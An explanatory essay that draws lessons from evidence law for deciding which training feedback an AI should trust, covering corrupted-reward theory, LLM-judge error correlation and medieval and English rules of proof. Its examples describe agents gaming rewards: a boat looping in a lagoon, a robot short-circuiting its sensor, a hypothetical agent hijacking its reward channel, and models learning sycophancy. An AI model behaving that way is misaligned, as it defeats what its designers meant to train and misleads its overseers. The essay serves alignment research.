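# What the Law of Evidence Teaches About Specifying Which Feedback an AI Should Trust

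## What is corrupted feedback, and why look to the law of evidence?

Corrupted feedback differs systematically from what the designers of an AI system meant to measure. Feedback here means any signal about how well an agent (a program that chooses actions) did during training, such as a rating, a preference between two answers or a test result. An agent with corrupted feedback can score well and still fail at its task. The law of evidence is the set of rules courts use to decide which testimony and documents to consider when they determine what happened. Courts face a related difficulty because witnesses err and lie, and the people with the most to gain from a false report are often the ones who bring it to court.

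A well-known example of corrupted feedback in AI comes from a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play in 2016. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but earned a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to distinguish the reward an agent observes from the true reward, which are easy to confuse.

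The boat learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The developers supply only a way of computing the reward, and the agent learns to steer by trial and error. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The true reward is what the designers mean to reward, which for the boat might be its finishing position or its time. In a slightly simplified version of Everitt and colleagues' notation, the observed reward is C(s, R(s)), where R(s) is the true reward in situation s and C is a "corruption function" that describes what happens to the true reward on its way to the agent. Over most of the race course, C changes nothing and the two rewards agree. In the lagoon, the true reward is zero but the observed reward is high. In another of their examples, a household robot discovers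 that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward there, however low, into the maximum.

This kind of error is worse than random noise. If a sensor reads too high about as often as it reads too low, the errors cancel out over many trials, and most reinforcement learning methods can cope with that. The lagoon's error is always in the same direction, so more laps only give the agent more of the same misleading evidence. Nothing keeps the error small either, because a worthless situation can receive the highest reward available.

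Corruption has many causes, and most of them involve no cheating. The program that computes the reward may have a bug. A human supervisor may misjudge what happened or be fooled by something that looks like good work. Tampering is the narrower case in which the party that gains from the corruption also causes it. An agent would be tampering if it took over the channel carrying its reward and fed itself the maximum, whereas the boat found a place where the scoring was already wrong.

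No one has a formula for scoring most of what people want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness, so developers ask people to judge its answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer first trains a language model to predict text. Human annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one, following a written policy. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate new answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, a variant developed by Anthropic, another AI system makes the comparisons, guided by a written list of principles.

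There are many steps between the designers' intention and the number the agent receives, and each can go wrong. Suppose annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model will then score agreement highly, and the language model will learn to agree, even though everyone followed the procedure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of sycophancy among the possible results of optimising for rough stand-ins for good behaviour, such as "helpfulness".

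One remedy is a fixed specification, a rule for which feedback counts as uncorrupted, written before training and not revised by it. For example, the rule might count a rating only if the rater was not deceived. Everitt and colleagues use a similar idea when they assume that designers can mark off a set of "safe" situations, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, where the designers have made virtually certain that observed and true reward agree. They also prove that an agent has no reliable way to learn the true reward without some assumption about corruption, so the idea of a rule is hard to avoid.

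The laboratory example is easier to apply than the deception example, because a developer can check whether a robot is in the laboratory. Whether a rater was deceived depends on what the rater believed, and a thoroughly deceived rater will sincerely deny it. To put the rule into practice, someone has to choose an outward sign of deception and base the rule on that sign, as courts have had to do many times.

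### How a trial handles testimony

In the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to the United States and much of the former British Empire, the two opposing parties in a trial each call witnesses and question the other side's. The judge decides whether each piece of evidence is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder may consider it at all. The fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, then decides the weight of the admitted evidence, meaning how much it counts. Jurors may completely disbelieve a witness they have been allowed to hear, but they are supposed to disregard evidence the judge has excluded, however persuasive they would have found it.

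Modern American law admits evidence generously by default. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in the US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless another provision excludes it. Many of the other rules are exceptions, and they vary in how exact they are. Rule 610 bars the use of a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support the witness's credibility, and a judge can apply it almost mechanically. Rule 403 leaves much more to the judge's discretion, allowing the judge to exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its value. Lawyers call the exact kind of provision a rule and the open kind a standard. "Count only rewards received in the laboratory" is a rule in this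 sense, while "Count a rating only if the rater was not deceived" is much closer to a standard. A computer can't use a judge's discretion to apply a standard unless someone builds a substitute for it.

What can go wrong with testimony? Suppose a witness tells the court that a blue car ran a red light. Legal writers traditionally distinguish four possible failures:

- **Perception.** The sun was in the witness's eyes, and the light was green.
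- **Memory.** The witness saw the light correctly but has since confused this junction with another.
- **Sincerity.** The witness is lying.
- **Narration.** The witness means one thing and the listeners understand another, perhaps because "the blue car" could be either of two cars.

Only one of the four is dishonesty, so a rule that tested reports only for honesty would miss the other three.

The standard safeguards are the oath, the fact-finder's chance to watch the witness speak, and cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer asks the questions. All three require the witness to be in court. If a witness only repeats what a bystander said about the light, the bystander's eyesight and honesty matter, but nobody can question the bystander. The bystander's statement is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that its contents are true. The person who made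 it is called the declarant. Common-law courts generally exclude hearsay but admit a good deal of it under exceptions.

Some of these failures have counterparts in training. The robot's short-circuited sensor is a failure of perception, and so is the supervisor's approval of work that only looks good. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that learns by watching a supervisor and misreads one of the supervisor's actions as a wish to stay put. The supervisor saw and remembered correctly and didn't mean to mislead, so the fault lies in narration. Caputo points out that human reviewers may interpret the same word in a policy differently, and that they get tired and distracted. The hijacked reward channel fits none of the four failures. It is more like a forged letter than a bad witness, because the person it is attributed to never made the report.

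### The comparison, and where it breaks

| In a trial | In training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Whoever or whatever gives the feedback: a rater, a scoring program, a reward model | A witness takes an oath and faces questions; a rating usually arrives as a bare number or a choice |
| Interested party | The agent | A litigant knows what winning is; an agent needs no motive, since training favours whatever raises observed reward |
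| Admissibility rule | Fixed specification | A judge interprets the rule in each case; a specification has to run as written |
| Fact-finder | Learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the agent in response to feedback | A jury delivers one verdict; the algorithm makes many small adjustments |

The looseness in the right-hand column is tolerable. A bigger problem is that the agent and the learning algorithm are parts of one system, while the litigant and the juror in a courtroom are different people. The litigant wants to win, the juror is supposed to have no stake in who does, and much of trial procedure exists to keep them apart. The formal definition of an agent used by Everitt and colleagues does not allow this separation. Their agent is a "policy", a function that takes the history of situations, actions and observed rewards and returns the next action. That one function covers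 both how the agent learns from feedback and what it does to get more of it.

This means that the learning algorithm's mistakes can compound, which a wrong verdict ordinarily does not. A jury that believes a liar returns a wrong verdict, but the liar is left largely unchanged. When the learning algorithm takes the lagoon's reward at face value, it produces an agent that visits the lagoon more often, so the next batch of evidence includes more visits to the lagoon.

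It also changes whom the rules protect. Exclusion makes sense for a fact-finder who is trying to get the facts right but might be misled. Training pushes an ordinary reinforcement learning agent towards more observed reward, not towards finding out what the true reward is, so by that standard the lagoon is a success. Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that maximises the true reward it expects given its beliefs about how rewards might be corrupted. This agent is much closer to a conscientious juror, though they show that it too can fail badly.

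Training from human feedback partly restores the separation, because the reward model is a distinct model with a job rather like a juror's. It is trained on annotators' choices and then scores new answers. But reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise those scores, which is like letting a litigant try thousands of versions of a story on the same juror and keep the one that worked. Courts don't allow this, and a litigant gets one hearing and perhaps an appeal.

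The mismatch limits which lessons carry over, but the comparison is still useful. Lessons about how people game a written test of reliability can carry over because they require only a party with something to gain and a test written in advance, and training has both. Lessons that depend on the good faith of an independent jury need more support before anyone applies them to an agent.

### Do the rules of evidence aim at truth?

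A trial also differs from the boat race in having an opponent with a reason to point out the lagoon. Debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has such an opponent too. By 2020, people interested in AI safety had already compared debate with evidence law. Court cases and election campaigns are both high-stakes arguments with human judges, but campaigns have fewer limits on what the speakers may do and are less concerned with truth. The rules of evidence developed from long experience of which arguments mislead people, and the exclusions can be read partly as a list of those arguments: appeals to a person's general character to show what he did on one occasion, second-hand statements, and some uses of a witness's old convictions. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid the arguments on such a list, or have a mediator remove them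 before the judge sees them.

All of this assumes that the rules of evidence became better at finding the truth as they developed. They may instead have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, which can conflict with finding the truth. The people who changed the rules could also have been mistaken about which kinds of evidence lead to wrong decisions.

A fair reply to the first doubt is that the rules of evidence aim mostly at truth. Rule 102 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives their purpose as "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination", and their content mostly fits. The bar for relevance is very low, about where one would set it if every scrap of information should shift a probability a little. It is lower still in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over material to the other. Most exclusions make sense as protection against errors people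 make in weighing evidence. The legal system has other goals, but it pursues them largely through other rules. Time limits on lawsuits serve finality, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt accepts more wrongful acquittals in return for fewer wrongful convictions. The clearest exceptions within evidence law are the privileges, which let a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of court, or let one spouse withhold certain evidence about the other. Privileges protect these relationships by keeping facts from the court, so American courts read them narrowly.

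The reply probably understates the exceptions. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914) the US Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using papers that officers had taken from a man's home without a warrant, and *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended the bar to the states. Courts exclude such papers because of how the police got them, even if nobody doubts they are genuine. This bar comes from constitutional law, but it still determines what a jury hears. A developer who copied it or the privileges into a specification would be discarding accurate feedback for reasons that may not apply in training, so developers need to check what each rule was for before borrowing it.

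The reply does not answer the second doubt at all. The drafters aimed at truth, but that is no evidence that they succeeded. A rule can rest on a sincere but mistaken theory of when people lie, and only evidence about how people behave can settle whether a given rule does.

### Law and alignment in 2026

By 2026, researchers had begun to treat law as a resource for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kolt and colleagues survey this young field, which they call "legal alignment", and divide it into three lines of research. The first aims to make AI systems comply with the content of the law, so that an AI agent writing an advertisement would avoid fraud. The second applies lawyers' methods of interpreting texts to vague instructions such as "respect privacy". The third uses legal institutions as models for designing AI systems and the arrangements around them.

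Evidence law has hardly featured in this research. Kolt and colleagues mention rules of evidence once, in passing, as something that new legislation can change. Caputo compares AI models to judges who must extend old principles and precedents to new cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides Constitutional AI into stages that correspond to making, applying and enforcing rules. The common concern is which rules an AI system should follow and how it should interpret them. In a jury trial, the judge decides such questions, while the jury decides what happened and whose account to accept. Corrupted feedback raises the kind of questions that the jury decides. Evidence law would fit best in the third line of research, where the examples so far are agency law, a trustee's duty of loyalty and shareholders' rights.

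## Can an agent learn without a rule about which feedback is honest?

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent needs some assumption about corruption in order to learn, whatever its learning method and however much it trains. Once somebody supplies such an assumption, the agent can learn, but it then depends on the assumption being true.

### The model

The proof uses an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The extended version, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, has six parts:

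- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a finite set of actions
- a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action
- the true reward function R
- the corruption function C, so that the observed reward in state s is C(s, R(s))

A world is one complete choice of these parts. The agent sees its current state and the observed reward there, but never R or C. It knows only that its world belongs to some class of possible worlds, and a larger class means it knows less.

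Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret. Let G(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect in a given world over a given number of steps. The regret of π is the highest G that any policy could reach in that world, minus G(π). If a policy that knew the world from the start would collect 100 and the agent collects 30, the agent's regret is 70. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the agent could have in any world in the class.

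### Every world has a mirror image

If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, and the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This result is called the "no-free-lunch" theorem.

1. Take any world and build its mirror image. The mirror's true reward is 1 − R(s), so the best states become the worst. Its corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x), which flips the true reward back and then corrupts it as before. The class contains everything, so it contains the mirror too.
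2. The observed reward in the mirror is C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)), which equals C(s, R(s)). The agent therefore sees the same thing in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
3. The true rewards of any state in the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps, an agent that expects a total of G in the original world must expect t − G in the mirror.
4. Pick the world with the widest gap between M, the most true reward any policy can collect, and m, the least. That gap, M − m, is the largest regret any policy can suffer anywhere in the class. The agent's regret in this world is M − G. In the mirror the best possible total is t − m, so its regret there is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m.
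5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to the household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 per step for either. The cakes could be worth 1 and the shower 0, or the reverse, if the cake reward is the corrupt one. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its regret is k in the first case and 100 − k in the second, so it can't guarantee a regret below 50, which is the expected regret from choosing by coin toss.

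Wet electronics corrupt reward sensors and ovens don't, but nobody learned that from the robot's reward signal. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the corrupt-cake world is a thousand times less likely than the corrupt-shower world. Both worlds predict exactly the same observations, so the odds will still be a thousand to one after a million steps. The robot's preference for one world over the other comes entirely from its starting odds, which amount to a rule about which feedback to trust.

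The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that trained systems usually fail. Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem does imply that when an agent reliably learns the true reward, somebody built in a correct assumption about corruption.

### Safe states and a cap on the rest

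Everitt and colleagues suggest that the designers name the safe states, such as the laboratory, and set a number q, assuming that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. If there are no safe states and q is as large as the number of states, the assumption rules nothing out and the theorem applies again. If q = 0, there is no corruption. The boat's lagoon would violate a cap on the size of each error, although such a cap might seem more natural.

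The list of safe states is an admissibility rule that the designers write by hand. It admits a whole category of feedback because of where the feedback came from, much as a hearsay exception admits a whole category of statements. It goes further than most legal rules because it also settles weight, requiring the agent to take a laboratory reward as exactly right. The cap is a stranger rule, because it limits how many of the unlisted sources are bad without identifying any of them.

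Even with both parts in place, a careful agent can do terribly. Everitt and colleagues show this for their agent that maximises expected true reward. The agent is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability for each possible world and updates those probabilities as it observes rewards. They make its task easy in other respects by letting it reach and stay in any state, and by giving many states high true reward.

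Suppose there are ten risky states and q is 2. The agent visits all ten, settles on a favourite and stays there. Another world in the class has the same observed rewards, but the favourite is really worth 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt, so this world is within the cap. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it stays with its favourite and gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1. With n risky states the regret per step is 1 − 1/n, so the worst case gets worse as n grows. An agent that just maximises observed reward can do equally badly. The Bayesian agent avoids this problem only if its starting beliefs leave it without a single favourite, which is true of almost no starting beliefs.

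The safe states don't help the agent. In the proof they all have the lowest true reward, so the agent gains nothing by staying in them. And a reliable reading in the laboratory contains no information about the kitchen.

Quantilisation partly solves the problem, using the cap but no list. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably land on a good one. Under the same easy conditions, average regret with a well-chosen threshold is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where N is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

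Everitt and colleagues also tried the method on a 25-square grid with one corrupt square. When the grid had four good squares, each worth 0.9, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The randomising agents averaged a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 when the grid had one good square. Randomising hedges against corruption without the agent ever learning which square is corrupt.

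### Reports from outside the shower

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets evidence about the shower only from its sensor, and only while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. In their model, whether a report is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. The agent can therefore treat each state where it can receive a report about the shower as an observer of the shower.

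The learnability theorem requires every state to have either at least one safe observer or more than 2q observers. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. In the proof, a safe observer is right by assumption. Where there is no safe observer, at most q of the observers are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with one another, and a majority vote gives the true reward. Under these conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed so badly before shrinks towards zero.

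Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this test whenever any state outside the safe ones is corrupt, because the agent gets feedback about each state only while in that state. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory can pass it, since the laboratory is a safe state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories could pass it too, because an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

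If q = 1, "more than 2q" means at least three observers, say the kitchen, the hall and the garden. If they report that the shower is worth 0, 0 and 1 respectively, the garden must be the corrupt one, because at most one observer is corrupt. The shower is therefore worth 0. Two observers would be enough if they agreed, since a shared error would require both to be corrupt. But if one reported 0 and the other 1, the robot couldn't tell which was right. The arithmetic is similar in old legal rules that required two witnesses to a fact.

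Now suppose the designers were wrong and q is really 2. The kitchen and the hall are both corrupt, the shower is still worth 0, and the reports are 1, 1 and 0. The robot concludes that the shower is worth 1 and rejects the only correct report. It would have needed five observers to be safe. The robot can't detect the mistake from these three reports, because three yes-or-no answers always split 3–0 or 2–1, and both splits are consistent with a single corrupt observer. It might detect the mistake by comparing reports about several rooms. If the kitchen were outvoted on one room and the hall on another, at least two observers would have to be corrupt.

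### When observers share a cause

The theorem depends only on how many observers are corrupt, so it holds whatever corrupted them, provided that q is right. But designers have to choose q, and a low failure rate for each observer doesn't justify a small q if the observers tend to fail together. If three observers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five observers the figure is 0.9%. If they all run the same faulty software and fail together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time however many there are, and each added observer raises q by one.

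Researchers can measure how often observers fail together by studying language models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

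A standard formula converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes: k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's panel it gives about 2.2. Some of the 51 cases may be matters of opinion, because people disagree about many of these sentences. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the right answers.

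Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different providers, each between 91% and 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges by the same formula. The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open models, but the smaller models were weaker judges, and a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

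Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes they share. This again relies on something like the safe states, because somebody has to vouch for the examples. Judges can also replace only some of the trusted data. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the need for trusted answers by more than half.

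### What is it worth to know where feedback fails?

Designers may know roughly where feedback goes wrong without knowing the right answers there. They might know, for example, that raters do well on cookery questions and badly on tax law. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models this with feedback that is unreliable in a fraction α of situations. Two possible worlds differ only in which of two actions is better in those situations, and the learner has to work out which world it is in. Labels there favour one action with probability ½ + ε, compared with ½ for an uninformative label. Gaikwad asks how much the learner gains from a "calibration oracle", which flags the unreliable situations.

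Gaikwad's theorems give a sample requirement of order 1/(αε²) for a learner without flags, the same as for one with flags. Gaikwad proves that without flags, the learner's expected loss after n labels is at least (γ/4)·exp(−nακ), where γ is the loss from picking the wrong world and κ is roughly 8ε² when ε is small. This minimum loss falls exponentially as labels accumulate, and solving for n gives the 1/(αε²) requirement. The theorems therefore do not support the abstract of the latest version, from 15 September 2025, which says that a learner without flags needs exponentially many samples while one with flags needs only about 1/(αε²).

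Suppose 1% of situations are unreliable, ε is 0.1, and the target loss is 1% of γ. Gaikwad's bound then requires at least about 4,000 labels without flags. The method with flags draws about 23,000 situations, but only about 230 of them carry a flag and need a label. If situations are easy to draw and hard to label, flags therefore save a lot of work, though the saving is not exponential.

Flags are also less informative than they look. A learner can know where feedback is unreliable without knowing the right answers there, just as a court can know that a witness is unreliable about money without knowing where the money went. The learner in Gaikwad's proof uses the majority of the flagged labels to identify which world it is in, so it must already know which way the labels lean in each world. If the labels could be either right or inverted, the mirror argument applies inside the flagged region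 and more labels don't help.

Inattentive raters cause a similar problem even when they aren't biased. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 51% of the time. The two answers might be almost equally good, or A might be much better but most raters might not be reading carefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the labels alone can't separate these cases. Unless raters are guaranteed to pay some minimum amount of attention, no fixed number of labels is sure to reveal which answer is better.

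*Rate or Fate?* (2026) suggests that a weak assumption about feedback can be enough when training uses an automatic checker that passes or fails each answer. In its model, the outcome depends only on whether right answers pass more often than wrong ones. If they do, training eliminates the wrong answers, so a checker that passed 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would still be useful. If the two rates are equal, training favors neither, and if wrong answers pass more often, they displace the right ones. Someone still has to know which case applies, and finding out requires some answers whose correctness is already known.

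The most complete result so far covers feedback from several sources. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider M sources that each compare the agent's behaviour with a reference policy in each of K rounds. A source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but they assume that each source's differences add up to at most ω over all of training. Their algorithm then has a regret of about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

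Extra sources therefore reduce noise but not bias. With K = 10,000 rounds and ω = 200, going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the noise term from 50 to 10, but the total only falls from 250 to 210. Ignoring the bias can lead to much larger regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased gives a regret of order ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. With these numbers, that is on the order of 10,000, as large as the number of rounds.

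The cap ω is another rule that somebody has to write in advance, and it must hold whatever the agent does, even if the agent repeats the same behaviour in every round. If the sources consistently overrate a lagoon, a boat circling it would use up a little of the allowance on each lap. To cover this, ω would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the guarantee would then no longer rule out a boat that circles for ever.

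## How did courts come to write rules about whom to believe?

In the thirteenth century, lawyers in continental Europe wrote rules about which reports a criminal court should trust, and a judge could apply many of them by counting. For a serious crime, the court could convict only if two eyewitnesses testified to the act or the accused confessed. This rule belonged to Roman-canon law, which university scholars and Church lawyers assembled from ancient Roman texts and the law of the Church. Courts across the continent followed this body of law, with many local differences, and parts of it lasted into the nineteenth century.

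### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Earlier courts had left hard cases to God. In an ordeal, the accused might carry a hot iron, and the state of the burn a few days later decided the verdict. The Church effectively ended this in 1215 by forbidding priests to take part, so human judges had to take over. In *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, Langbein (1978) argues that people would accept a fallible judge in God's place only if the law left the judge almost nothing to decide. Checking whether there were two eyewitnesses left little to the judge's discretion, but convicting on a bloodstain required a personal inference. So if nobody had seen the killing, the court could not convict a man whom neighbours saw running from the victim's house, even if he was carrying the bloody dagger and the stolen goods.

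Lawyers valued such clues as fractions of a proof. One eyewitness made a half proof. The dagger was a quarter proof and the stolen goods were another quarter, so together they also made a half. A half proof was not enough to convict, but it allowed the court to question the suspect under torture, which might produce the missing confession. Adding the fractions ignored the possibility that both clues had the same explanation. A man who had stumbled on the body and robbed it might have had both the goods and the dagger. Counting nine AI judges as nine independent votes is the same mistake if the judges tend to err together.

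The lawyers were more careful with eyewitnesses. Courts questioned them separately and in secret, and asked about the time, the place, and perhaps even the weather and what people were wearing. The model was the biblical story of Daniel, who exposed two elders' false charge of adultery by asking each of them alone under which tree he had seen the couple together. Church lawyers also used a Roman text that told judges to notice whether witnesses were repeating a single prepared speech, since two witnesses who agree because they rehearsed together provide no more evidence than one.

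### Who counted as a witness

Two witnesses made full proof only if the law accepted both of them. Anyone could testify unless the law prohibited it, but the law prohibited many people. Tancred of Bologna, a Church lawyer, listed them in a manual of about 1216, partly translated in the Ames Foundation's *Glossators*. A Latin verse helped students remember seven of the grounds for exclusion: slavery, sex, age, lack of reason, bad reputation, poverty and lack of faith. Tancred added criminals, people testifying in their own cases, parents and children of the parties, members of their households, and enemies.

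A later treatise of disputed authorship, which appears in the Ames Foundation's *Commentators*, gives reasons for some of these bans. It says that slaves would hide the truth for fear of their masters, that the poor were easier to bribe than the rich, and that women were changeable. In each case the lawyers wanted to exclude witnesses who were ready to lie, but they couldn't observe that readiness directly, so they used a visible trait as a proxy.

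Some lawyers treated poverty as a sign that a witness might lie, and wanted to bar anyone who owned less than fifty gold coins from testifying. Tancred objected that this would exclude many holy men and even the apostles, and proposed to bar only those paupers whom the court presumed willing to lie for money. His version is fairer, but it makes the judge decide who is honest, which the fifty-coin rule avoided by using a test any clerk could apply.

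The lawyers also made exceptions where a ban would have excluded too much evidence. Women could not testify in criminal cases but could in most others. Parents could testify about their children's marriages because, as Pope Clement III put it, they knew more about the matter than others did. The treatise says friars should be compelled to testify because the means of proof would otherwise be too limited.

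When the witnesses on one side contradicted those on the other, Tancred told the judge to try first to reconcile their accounts. If that failed, the judge should prefer the more trustworthy witnesses, which meant, among other things, the freeborn over the freed, the old over the young, nobles over commoners, men over women and the rich over the poor. If the witnesses were of equal standing, the side with more witnesses won. If the numbers were equal too, the defendant won.

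### How mechanical was the system in practice?

Later writers believed that judges applied these rules mechanically. One nineteenth-century French historian compared the judge to a harpsichord, which sounds whatever note the player strikes. Damaška, in *Evaluation of Evidence* (2019), argues that this was mostly true of acquittals but not of convictions.

The two eyewitnesses had to be unimpeachable, and the judge decided whether they were. Judges were supposed to look for contradictions in a witness's testimony. Damaška adds, in a passage quoted in Choo's (2020) review of the book, that they also watched for blushing, stammering and hesitation. A judge who caught a witness lying on one point could reject the rest of that witness's testimony. The law therefore never forced a judge to order death or mutilation for someone the judge thought innocent, though it could require the judge to withhold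 those penalties from someone the judge was sure was guilty if there were not two acceptable witnesses.

Judges resented the second effect and found ways to soften it. They could impose a lesser punishment, such as banishment or a fine, when the proof was weaker. They could also give a judgment that neither convicted nor acquitted, which left the suspect under restrictions and allowed the case to reopen if better proof turned up. A minority of legal writers went further and would have allowed the full penalty whenever the evidence was overwhelming.

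Damaška also gives a wider range of reasons for the rules than Langbein does, including the authority of Roman law and the Bible, Christian teaching on bloodshed, and the Church's wish to supervise its lower courts. The wish to supervise helps explain why the rules counted witnesses, since a higher court reading a file can check the number of witnesses much more easily than it can check whether the judge was right to believe them. How often judges used their freedom is harder to establish because studies of court archives are fragmentary. Damaška therefore relies on treatises, practitioners' manuals and the opinions that legal experts gave in particular cases, which show what judges were allowed and expected to do but are weaker evidence of what they did.

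### English jurors stop knowing the facts

England replaced the ordeal with the jury. Early jurors were local people who already knew something about the dispute or went and found out. Nobody needed rules about what they could hear, because much of what they knew came from outside the courtroom. Over several centuries, jurors became passive and learned the facts from witnesses at the trial, so judges could control what they heard.

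English law seldom required a particular number of witnesses, though treason was an important exception. Courts relied mainly on the oath. A witness called on God to punish any lie, so the oath could deter only someone who believed that God would. Courts therefore refused atheists as witnesses. In *Omichund v. Barker* (1744) they accepted Hindu witnesses who swore in their own manner, since these witnesses also believed in a god who punished falsehood. Quakers held the required belief, but their religion forbade them to swear. Parliament let them make a solemn affirmation instead, in civil cases from 1696 but in criminal cases only from 1828.

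English law also barred witnesses with a financial stake in the outcome. The parties to a civil case could not testify, and neither could anyone else who stood to gain or lose even a farthing, the smallest coin. A father with no money at stake could testify for his son. Love for a son is surely a stronger motive to lie than a farthing, but a court can establish whether a witness will gain a farthing and has no comparable way to measure affection. Lawyers learned to satisfy the rule by having an interested witness sign a document giving up his stake, which made him acceptable even though his sympathies had not changed.

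The first influential English book on the subject, Geoffrey Gilbert's *The Law of Evidence*, appeared in 1754, long after its author's death. Gilbert, a senior judge, took from the philosopher John Locke the idea that belief comes in degrees, and ranked types of evidence accordingly. He put public records first, private deeds lower, and the spoken testimony of witnesses below the documents. A party had to produce the best evidence that the nature of the fact allowed. Tancred had ranked speech above writing, on the ground that "living voice is stronger than dead". Neither man had tested whether his ranking matched how much trust each type of evidence deserved.

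### When did the hearsay rule arise, and why?

In 1603 a court tried Sir Walter Raleigh for plotting to kill King James I. The main evidence was a written confession by an alleged fellow plotter, Lord Cobham, who had since withdrawn it. Raleigh asked the judges to bring Cobham to court to face him. The prosecution refused to produce Cobham, and the court convicted Raleigh without giving him a chance to question his accuser. A modern common-law court would regard Cobham's confession as hearsay.

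Historians disagree about when courts began to exclude hearsay. According to John Henry Wigmore, the American author of the most influential treatise on evidence, judges began to exclude unsworn hearsay in the 1670s and were excluding sworn hearsay as well by 1696 (summarised in Sewrattan, 2016, *Lost in translation*). Langbein studied the notes that an English chief justice, Dudley Ryder, kept of his trials in the 1750s, and found that courts still received plenty of hearsay, although lawyers already felt that something was wrong with it. He argues that the modern rule took shape only later, as lawyers came to dominate trials.

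The two accounts partly describe different things. A judge can announce a rule in a famous case long before ordinary courts enforce it, and *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (Sevier, 2023) describes the early enforcement as inconsistent and incomplete at best. Langbein's evidence is the better guide to what juries heard in ordinary trials, because it comes from a judge's private notes, which record what happened even when nobody thought it important enough to report.

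The dispute over the hearsay rule's purpose matters more to anyone thinking of borrowing the rule. Wigmore held that the rule existed only to protect cross-examination, and that cross-examination mattered because untrained jurors would otherwise give second-hand statements too much weight. If he was right, the rule compensates for weak fact-finders, and a court without a jury largely doesn't need it.

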